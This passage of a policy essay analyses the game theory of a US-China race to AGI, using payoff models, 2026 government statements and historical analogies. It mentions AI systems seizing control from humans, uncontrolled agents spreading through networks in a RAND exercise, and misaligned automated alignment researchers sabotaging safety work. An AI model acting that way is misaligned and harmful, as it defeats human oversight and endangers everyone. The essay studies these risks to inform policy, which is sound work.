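With a prize of 10, a state does better to wait if it sees at least a 35% chance that its rival is holding back. Doubling D lowers that threshold to 17.5%, so a worse catastrophe does deter, by making a state willing to wait on weaker evidence. Fear of losing has the opposite effect. If the state counted defeat by a rival that kept control as a loss of 10, the threshold would rise from 35% to 54%.

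A government that thinks its rival is more careful than itself has a reason to let the rival go first. If it thinks the rival is less careful, a larger D gives it a stronger reason to deploy, an effect Tan calls the "saviour premium".

The row for a rival that deploys a year later uses Tan's assumption that each extra year of safety research helps, but less than the year before. If five years of research give an 80% chance of alignment, a sixth raises it to about 85.5%. Yet Tan compares leading and following as if AGI would arrive at the same time in both cases. A rival that no longer feared being overtaken might take the extra year. If so, a state that drops out makes the world safer even though the rival still builds AGI.

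Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to think that faster development is less safe. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI systems before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are useful only if developers can stop when a system fails, and a race makes stopping harder. Laws, treaties and public debate also take time, and better alignment techniques can't replace them, because many of the dangers do not come from misalignment. For example, a small group might use an obedient AGI to seize power, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions that they could no longer regain control of them.

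### The option of waiting together

In Tan's comparison, somebody always deploys AGI. He models its value as growing unpredictably over time, but neither threshold depends on that growth. He leaves the value of being able to wait as a question for future research.

Suppose the two states agree to wait a year and then race on equal terms. If the prize is still 10, the extra year of safety research makes the later race worth −10.7 to each state, while deploying first today is worth −13. If D is 200, the later race is worth −25.2 and deploying first today is worth −33. So even with a race to follow, each state would rather keep the agreement than break it, as long as it trusts the other to do the same. The advantage of waiting grows with D.

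If an indefinite agreement is worth 0, most of the suicide region is an assurance game. At a prize of 10, for example, each state prefers mutual waiting (0) to deploying alone (−13), and deploying alone to letting the rival deploy (−20). Both states might deploy, as Tan predicts, but they might also both wait. Above the survival threshold, deploying alone is better than mutual waiting, and the contest becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

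Mazarr suggests in his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that mutual restraint, assurance and resilience could be an alternative to threats of preventive war.

Tan's result is also compatible with the one-round RAND model from Abraham and colleagues, although they reach different conclusions. In the RAND model, the shared harm deters a country only if its rival is keeping to the baseline pace, and Tan studies only the case in which the rival is already racing. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since RAND models a choice made before the race starts and he models deployment once it is under way. The results therefore conflict only if they describe the same stage of the race.

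Tan accepts that monitoring could restore D's deterrent effect. If a leader could verify that its rival was years from AGI, it would have no need to preempt and could wait until its own system was worth the risk. But he expects this to fail near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous. A lagging state that learned through monitoring that its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

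### Is the prize as large as it looks?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a state's own interests. They use "racing" to mean letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive decisions about AI. They first grant the main assumptions of those who favour a race, including that AGI is feasible soon and would give its owner a decisive advantage. Later they question how decisive that advantage would be.

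They suggest that a state may need a wide lead, not just first place. If AI capability were measured in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on enough drones and other weapons, and if robotics progresses slowly, a state with very capable AI might still take years to manufacture them.

Wide leads may also be hard to keep. A follower can train its own models on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies in 2025 at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means withstanding a top-priority operation by a major state. A rival that still couldn't catch up might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

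An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could give the builder a wide lead. But if the builder lost control of the systems along the way, no state would hold the advantage.

In Tan's model, these doubts correspond to a smaller prize or a larger share for the loser. If the follower could catch up enough to keep 40% of the prize, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 6.25. An agreement to share the prize would have a similar effect. The state would have less to gain by being first, but it would be no more afraid of a catastrophe, because D still cancels.

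### Can a state change what its rival does?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They consider that certainty unrealistic. A state that races because it expects its rival to race may convince the rival that it has to race too, and so cause the race it predicted.

They also denied that the United States and China were in an AGI race in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and companies, and developers were publishing many advanced models for anyone to download. The new Super Intelligence Force has somewhat changed the American position, but a country can want to lead without having decided to race regardless of what its rival does.

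In the assurance game from the previous section, with both risks at 20%, the state's better choice depends on whether its restraint influences the rival. If the rival has a fixed 30% chance of holding back, racing is worth −1.56 on average and holding back is worth −1.82, so the state should race. If the state's restraint raises that chance to 60%, holding back is worth −1.04 and becomes the better choice. An increase to a little over 40% would be enough. But the rival has to see the restraint, and nobody has measured how strongly either government would respond to it.

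Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument by adjusting a matrix in three steps. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | Racing alone | Mutual restraint | Mutual race | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After questioning the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

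Including the dangers of a mutual race lowers its payoff, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Doubts about the prize remove the gain from being the only one to race. The game becomes an assurance game only in the last row, where cooperation raises the value of restraint from 3 to 5.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on cooperation being possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have in mind enforceable safety standards, joint research and possibly an agreement not to build AGI at all, but they admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing such agreements, beyond severe economic sanctions. Their case would depend less on cooperation if they had also counted the danger that a solo project loses control. A large enough q would bring the 4 below 3 even without a treaty.

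In every row, a state does better by matching a racing rival than by being left behind, as Tan also holds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure of this than their numbers suggest, because they note that extinction might be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. If a mutual race were worth less than 0, a state would do better to concede.

### Sabotage and repeated play

A state can also try to stop its rival by force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. The methods would range from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. If such threats worked, a rival's deployment would no longer be certain, and D would matter again.

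Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about whether to recommend sabotage. It might buy time for safety research, but better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers train advanced AI without huge data centres that a rival could target. If cyber defences improved, missiles might be the only way left to threaten a data centre, and a government could fire them because of faulty intelligence. An AGI race would bring its own nuclear dangers, since autonomous weapons might disable command systems, and faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to talk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether sabotage or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

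Root models sabotage as part of the contest between the United States and China. In his one-round game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repetition could help countries cooperate because each could punish the other for speeding up. Whether repetition helps evidently depends on what rivals can do to each other between rounds.

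Root does find a possible route to cooperation when he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. These risks could give both countries a reason to support nonproliferation.

Tan's cancellation can fail when risk accumulates and each country's activity adds to the total. Suppose each country still racing creates a 2% chance of catastrophe per round. Over ten rounds, the total risk is about 33% if both race and 18% if only one does, so a country that stops removes only its own contribution. If defeat is as bad as victory is good (W = L) and catastrophe is more than about 5.5 times as bad as defeat, stopping is better even against a rival certain to continue.

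## Would governments count the risk at all?

Every calculation so far has given D its full weight in a government's decision, but sceptics expect officials to leave out most of the harm from loss of control, because they don't believe in it, because it would fall on other people, or because it would come after they had left office.

A partial count changes the break-even risk a great deal. A government that counts only a share of D will race against a restrained rival whenever q is below W/(W + share × D). With W = 1 and D = 9, the threshold moves as follows:

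| Share of D counted | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| Half | 18% |
| A tenth | 53% |
| A hundredth | 92% |

A government that counted a tenth of the harm would race alone at any solo risk between 1% and 25%, the range the surveys suggest.

### Reasons to discount the harm

Officials have long dealt with hostile states but have never faced runaway machines. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They think the political scientist James Fearon discounts the threat for a similar reason when he asks how anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. They reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu call defeat by a more capable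 opponent an immediate risk and misalignment a prospective one.

This may describe how officials feel, but it is a poor argument for racing, because no state has ever lost a war to a superintelligence either. L and D both depend on a system that does not exist, so a government that fears defeat but dismisses loss of control is accepting only part of the same forecast.

Other officials might believe in the danger and race anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three think similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Proof that the risk was that high would not change these officials' minds, because they would already have accepted it. The warning is about what officials might do, and is not evidence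 that any have done it.

Short terms of office could also reduce the share of D that a leader counts. Suppose a president with three years left expects to win the race in that time, while a loss of control is equally likely at any point in the next ten years. A president who cared only about events in office would count 30% of the harm, which raises the break-even risk from 10% to 27%. But the same president would ignore a prize that arrived after the term ended, so short terms favour racing only if the benefits come sooner than the disaster. The argument also applies less to China, which abolished presidential term limits in 2018.

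Another reason to discount the risk is that the builder keeps the gains while everybody shares the harm. Catalini and colleagues make this argument about companies. In their model, a company that deploys AI agents keeps the profits but pays for only part of the damage when an unchecked agent goes wrong. As that share approaches zero, so does the company's spending on checks. They recommend liability rules and compulsory insurance to make companies bear the cost.

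The argument is weaker for states, since extinction is just as bad for a state when others suffer it too. A government that ignores foreigners will run more risk than a planner who cares about the whole world, but it still has to consider its own D. The comparison with companies works better for smaller disasters, where most of the damage might fall abroad.

A government's interests can also differ from its citizens'. Mutual restraint might be better for the people of both countries even if each government would gain power and rank by racing alone. But if loss of control killed everyone, officials would die with the public, so the two sets of interests would largely coincide. They would differ more if a disaster killed many people but left the government in place, or if victory strengthened the government against its own citizens.

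Officials also rely on others to estimate L. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the American technology industry, which has privileged information and a commercial interest in favourable policies. They compare this to earlier cases in which such groups exaggerated foreign dangers. If the industry supplies a high estimate of L and a low estimate of q, an official could weigh both honestly and still choose to race.

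### Security as a lead over rivals

Catalini and colleagues give the sceptics a formula. They assume that governments in a geopolitical contest value relative capability over absolute safety, and they write a state's security as

own capability − rivalry × rival's capability,

where rivalry is a positive number that measures how much the state minds its rival's progress. Safety work slows the growth of capability. They conclude that both states will cut safety to the minimum, and call the contest a prisoner's dilemma.

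To illustrate the formula's assumptions, suppose two states both start with a capability of 10. A year of careful development adds 1, and a year of racing adds 3.

| Rivalry | Both careful | Racing alone | Left behind | Both racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 1.5 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −8.5 | −6.5 |

Racing improves a state's security by 2, whatever its rival does and however strong the rivalry is. The strength of the rivalry affects only whether both states would have been better off being careful. If it is above 1, they would have been, which makes the contest a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.5, both prefer a mutual race to mutual caution, so by this measure there is no dilemma.

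States race in this model because the formula has no term for catastrophe. If each racing state added a 3% risk of a catastrophe with D = 100, each would expect to lose 3 and gain 2 by racing, so neither would race. If governments counted only half of D, the expected loss would fall to 1.5 and both would race again. The formula describes how a government behaves if it ignores the risk. We have to look at what real governments say and do to find out whether they ignore it.

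### The American record

The July 2025 AI Action Plan is largely what the sceptics would expect. Rendall and colleagues cite the administration's aim of "global AI dominance" and its promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", and find little official concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The plan does recommend federal research on AI control and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It therefore treats unreliability as a limit on American power, which falls far short of treating loss of control as a threat to the country's survival.

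In September 2026, as several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace, President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The inclusion of auditors suggests that the government sees some danger, but the accord is not legally enforceable, so it places little burden on the companies and does not reduce the United States' lead.

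By November Trump had softened his tone. He told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulations, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He also said that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety regulations. At a summit in Shenzhen that month, he called superintelligence "almost completely good" but said that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He still opposed any "globalist regulation".

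We can't tell from these statements how much of D the administration counts. A government that thought q was near zero would make much the same statements as one that accepted a 10% risk and ignored most of the harm, or one that expected an enormous prize.

American chip policy suggests that the administration has not consistently acted on a fear of defeat either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected a Chinese victory to be ruinous would not normally let companies sell China the means to win. The policy has since tightened. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed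 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Some members of Congress give the danger more weight. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting where Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and security and AI experts discussed how the government could prepare for misuse, proliferation and loss of control. Participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous systems could threaten national security and global stability, even though nobody knew when AGI might arrive. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA, but neither measure is law.

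### The Chinese record

Chinese officials have named loss of control more directly. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, warns that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

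Such language is only weak evidence of what China would give up to avoid the danger. "Control" can also refer to political control, since Chinese rules require public generative AI services to uphold socialist values. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* also describes a 2026 speech in which Xi set out a plan for China to become the world's top AI provider, and compares the plan to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. But a country can supply most of the world's AI without being first to superintelligence, so this ambition is more compatible with restraint than a plan for military dominance would be.

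Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, China's apparent restraint could come from fear of losing control, doubt that superintelligence is near, or a preference for using AI across its economy. Only fear of losing control would show that China counts D. If the reason is either of the other two, China might start to race once superintelligence looked achievable.

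### What the two governments agreed

On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of superintelligence, with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the White House announcement alongside the Chinese government's, which is worded almost identically but uses "AI" where the American text has "Super Intelligence".

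Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel would let either side quickly warn the other. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent also cautioned against illusions about the countries' differences over AI.

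Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Neither government put this into a written statement released after the talks, according to VOA. Seven weeks earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, a plan in some tension with the reported agreement.

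According to Frudd, Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that the United States "must stay ahead" in the race. So far, the two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people involved in military decisions, but neither has agreed to build anything more slowly.

Such measures can still be useful. Rendall and colleagues note that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence. They compare sharing safety research to what the United States did during the Cold War, when it decided to give the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two countries remained rivals and kept building weapons. A government can therefore take the danger of an accident into account and act on it while continuing to race. It will hold back only if it gives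 that danger enough weight to forgo a possible victory.

### The atomic bomb and the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project faced a version of this choice. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a leader of the project. Hans Bethe worked through the physics and found such a reaction virtually impossible, and the project continued.

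The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied there had ever been such a chance. If Compton's figure really was his break-even risk, it implies that D was about 333,000 times W. At that ratio, even a 1% solo risk would be more than 3,000 times the break-even level.

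Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a report written after the first explosions. They found that at any temperature, heated air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it. They still thought further work was desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

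The episode counts against the claim that people in a race will always ignore a speculative catastrophe. Compton and his colleagues feared that Nazi Germany might get the bomb first, about as immediate a threat of defeat as any government is likely to face. They still examined the possible catastrophe, and Compton, at least, said he would have accepted defeat to avoid it.

But the answer allowed them to continue, so nobody had to act on that principle. A small group of scientists made the judgement in secret, and it is much less clear that political leaders would have accepted a recommendation to stop. The physicists could also use measured properties of nuclei and radiation to calculate what would happen. Governments have no equation for predicting whether an AI system will keep the goals its developers intended, and experts' estimates of the risk range from below 0.01% to about half.

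Even the physicists could be badly wrong. Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. When a calculated risk is as small as three in a million, the chance of an error in the calculation may be larger.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

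The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its official texts. It then expanded its secret biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Part of that programme was Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation created soon after the signing, which developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

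The Soviet biological weapons programme continued even after an accident killed at least 66 people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, traced the outbreak to the facility by showing that most victims had been living or working in a narrow zone downwind of it. Western governments did not learn the full extent of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

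This is strong evidence that a government may sign a ban, break it and tolerate harm to its own citizens. It also weakens the hope that outsiders will notice a large project, since Biopreparat's laboratories could pass for pharmaceutical research. An AGI project could similarly hide behind commercial data centres, although their demand for power and advanced chips would give inspectors more to look for. The convention had no inspections, so its failure is only weak evidence about how an agreement with inspections would fare.

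The precedent is weaker evidence of how governments would treat loss of control. Soviet leaders could expect an escaped germ to kill people in one city or region while the state survived, so D was small compared with the value they placed on the weapons. A government that accepted the risk to Sverdlovsk might still refuse a risk to its own existence.

Fear of American cheating also sustained the programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States had a secret programme too, even though President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. He changed his mind after he inspected American sites in 1991 and found no sign of one. Soviet leaders may have had other motives, but officials who thought as Alibek did were in something like an assurance game, but were wrong about what the other side was doing.

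### An experiment with an unknown threshold

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must become before its developers can no longer control it, so how governments respond to that uncertainty matters. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten.

Each student had 20 chips to keep or contribute to the group. Ten of them cost €0.10 each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone in it lost €15. Students could propose targets and make pledges, but the pledges were not binding.

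Most groups that knew the threshold contributed enough to avoid the loss. If each member gives 15 chips, the group exactly reaches the threshold of 150. Anyone who then kept back a €1 chip would save €1 but trigger the €15 loss, so nobody has a reason to defect while the others cooperate. This is an assurance game, and the students' pledges helped them coordinate.

Other groups knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Within that range, withholding a €1 chip raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This costs the student €0.15 on average, plus the €0.05 payment, so the student still saves €0.80. The total cost to all ten members is €2. The uncertainty turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation collapsed, and most of these groups failed to prevent the disaster.

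Barrett and Dannenberg also found that groups still cooperated well when the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

These results suggest that disagreement over whether D is nine or 99 times W might damage an AGI agreement less than disagreement over where the danger begins. A government can always tell itself that one more training run will probably be safe. Tests that identified a dangerous level of capability could therefore help even if they didn't make AI safer, provided that both governments trusted them.

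The students were playing for small sums, and each of their decisions changed the group's risk only slightly. In a race between two superpowers, each state would account for a larger share of the risk. If a state's next step added ten percentage points to the risk rather than one point, that state would have a much stronger selfish reason to stop. So the experiment is most relevant to a race that advances by many small steps.

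### How officials might react in a crisis

The research organisation RAND has run exercises, *Infinite Potential*, that put participants closer to the position of real officials. In each, 10 to 16 people chosen for their careers and experience spend two hours on an imagined AI crisis, often playing senior members of the National Security Council.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, claiming to have passed a threshold that amounted to AGI.

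Participants' views of the danger help explain why they disagreed about what to do. Those who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to the threat of falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

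This supports the idea that perception matters, since participants facing the same scenario made different choices. But it doesn't show that a safety briefing would persuade a supporter of racing to favor restraint. Someone who already wants to race has a motive to play down the danger.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a different scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which a massive cyberattack hits the United States. About a week later in the game, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it and are spreading through networks around the world. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought existing capabilities were inadequate, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so widely.

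As the scenario shows, a government could also miscount the risk by mistaking a loss of control for a foreign attack. It might then race harder or retaliate. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted faster technical analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance. The exercises focused on what would help in a crisis, so they can't show whether the same people would have slowed AI development to prevent one.

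### Can official perception change?

In the main example from Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause is stable when the loss from a catastrophe is more than 1.59 times the value of a safe win. Above 8.86 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. If the true ratio were 9, governments that counted the whole loss would each pause. If they counted half of it, they would be in an assurance game, in which each pauses only if it expects the other to. If they counted a tenth, both would race. A change in what governments believe about the loss could therefore matter as much as a treaty.

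Some evidence suggests that beliefs are changing. Between September and November, Trump went from rejecting brakes to announcing "joint guardrails" with China. Warnings now come from inside the industry too. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a 22 November essay that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence, VOA reports. Alibek's case suggests that direct evidence about a rival can change the mind of even a committed participant in an arms programme.

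But Trump also said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", and his administration was tightening chip controls and promising to stay ahead. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, discussing military AI, told VOA that fatal mistakes would recur until a catastrophic error forced everyone to reconsider. That would be too late if the first such error was a permanent loss of control. Rendall and colleagues also worry that governments might become complacent if early AGI systems appeared to be aligned, as they think states have about nuclear deterrence after decades without a nuclear war.

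Persuading officials to take superintelligence seriously could make a race more likely. An official who thinks it is science fiction ignores W and L as well as D. Evidence that superintelligence is close would make all three seem real, but a defence ministry would find the prize and the threat of defeat easier to understand than D. Rendall and colleagues note that official scepticism may currently reduce the risk of a preventive war, because states rarely attack a nuclear power over something they think is harmless. Evidence about how systems escape control would encourage restraint more than general warnings about how powerful they will become.

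## Would states trust their own safety work?

A government can take loss of control seriously and still race if it thinks the danger comes mainly from other countries' systems. If it accepts a break-even risk of 10% but puts the solo risk of its own project at 5%, it will race against a restrained rival and consider itself prudent. Whether it is right depends on how well it can judge its own safety work.

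### What a lead could buy

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes using part of a long lead either to pause for six months or to move much of the project's computing power from capability research to alignment research. He thinks a leader only two months ahead would have no margin for either.

In the *IIIc. Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner explains how researchers would use the time. They would start by aligning systems somewhat more capable than people, using methods that already exist in early form. For example, one AI system could flag a suspicious line in a million lines of code for a human to review. Researchers could also search a model's internal workings for signs of lying, or study whether a model that learns honesty on questions people can check stays honest on questions they can't. Aschenbrenner and his colleagues at OpenAI tested a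 version of the last idea by having a small model supervise a larger one. The method closed only part of the performance gap between the two models.

If developers could trust these systems, they would put millions of copies to work on aligning much more capable successors. The copies might then do years' worth of research in a few months.

Tan's learning curve, on which each extra year of safety research helps less than the last, gives a rough idea of how much depends on this. If the risk starts at 20% after five years of research, a lead spent entirely on safety would reduce it as follows:

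| Lead spent on safety | Risk, research at the old speed | Risk, research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 19% | 12% |
| 6 months | 17% | 4% |
| 2 years | 11% | 0.03% |

Without automation, even two years would leave the risk slightly above a break-even level of 10%, whereas six months with automation would be more than enough to bring it below that. But the figures in the last column hold only if the automated researchers are aligned. If there were a 10% chance that they were misaligned and would sabotage the work badly enough to cause a loss of control, the total risk would stay above 10% however long they worked, unless somebody caught them.

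Aschenbrenner raises this problem himself. He also worries that alignment research may be harder to automate than capability research because its results are harder to measure. He is very optimistic that the technical problem can be solved, but calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan" given the stakes. The months help only if a government keeps capability roughly constant during them.

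A state also needs a lead before it can use one for safety work. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the United States extend its lead over China to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes a dangerous race more likely. If American talk of winning led China to spend more on AGI, the United States could lose some of the lead it meant to use for safety. Fist and colleagues partly allow for this by also recommending work on verification and diplomacy.

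### Careful builders at the front

AI companies have made a related argument that doesn't require a two-year lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes his company's approach as a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic set out to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that rivals would start to compete on safety in what he calls a "race to the top".

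In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the chance of losing control of an AI system depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being set in advance. His reasoning challenges any model that treats q as a fixed number. It also means that if several groups can build powerful AI, it matters a great deal which of them does.

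A developer who tests a system for a year probably faces less risk than one who doesn't test it at all. But every developer can tell itself that it is the careful one, and has commercial or political reasons to believe it. A company that wanted to lead because it was cautious may also have to give up some of that caution to stay ahead.

Amodei no longer thinks careful building is enough. In September 2026 he called for a slower pace, arguing that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported tighter restrictions on chips.

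Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he sees a contradiction in assuming that AI could become powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong, and that the United States would still control it. An advocate of careful building can reply that the United States would be more likely to control it than a less careful rival would, which turns the argument into a comparison of each side's risk of losing control.

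### The saviour premium

In the basic version of Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, both states' systems are equally safe, so D cancels out of the choice between leading and following. Suppose instead that a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70%. It then sees a 20% risk in going first and a 30% risk in letting the rival go first.

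If the follower gets no share of the prize, the advantage of leading over following is

(1 − own risk)W − investment cost + D × (rival's risk − own risk).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, which is what a state thinks it gains by keeping a less careful rival from deploying first. With D at 100, the premium is 100 × (0.30 − 0.20), or 10.

That is large compared with the other numbers in the example. With an investment cost of 1 and a prize of 10, the state expects to lose 13 by leading and 30 by following. Even if victory were worth nothing, the state would still lead, because it would expect to lose only 21 by doing so.

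If D doubles to 200, the premium doubles to 20. So a government that fears catastrophe more has a stronger reason to hurry, as long as it believes it is safer than its rival. Tan infers that a warning shot would speed up the race between two states that each trust themselves more than the other, though he expects it to have little effect otherwise.

This holds only if the rival is likely to deploy. If there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival is holding back, the risk from waiting falls below 30% × 2/3, or 20%. Waiting is then safer than deploying, and a larger D favours waiting again. A state that trusts its own safety work can therefore still be persuaded to wait, but it needs more reassurance. With a prize of 10, it should wait if it sees at least a 57% chance that the rival is holding back, compared with 35% when both systems are equally safe. If D doubles, the 57% falls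 to 45%.

A warning shot could also make a government trust its own safety work less. If its own system caused the accident and the government lowered its estimate of its own safety from 80% to 70%, the premium would disappear.

The premium can be justified. Tan notes that states might invest different amounts in safety research, which would create a real difference in risk. If one state's project is safer, everybody is better off if that state goes first. But two states' projects can't each be safer than the other. Suppose both systems have a 70% chance of being aligned, but each state believes its own has an 80% chance. Each may then rush to finish first, thinking this will reduce the risk from 30% to 20%, when the risk will be 30% whichever state wins.

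A state with a real safety advantage can also lose it by rushing to deploy before a less safe rival. On Tan's learning curve, deploying 15 months early would lower the state's chance of alignment from 80% to 70%, so it would end up building a less safe system itself.

In Tan's interpretation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified acceleration by a belief that they are safer than their rivals. A government could reason the same way with less information, since it can inspect its own companies but may know very little about safety work in the other country.

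### When the most confident state decides

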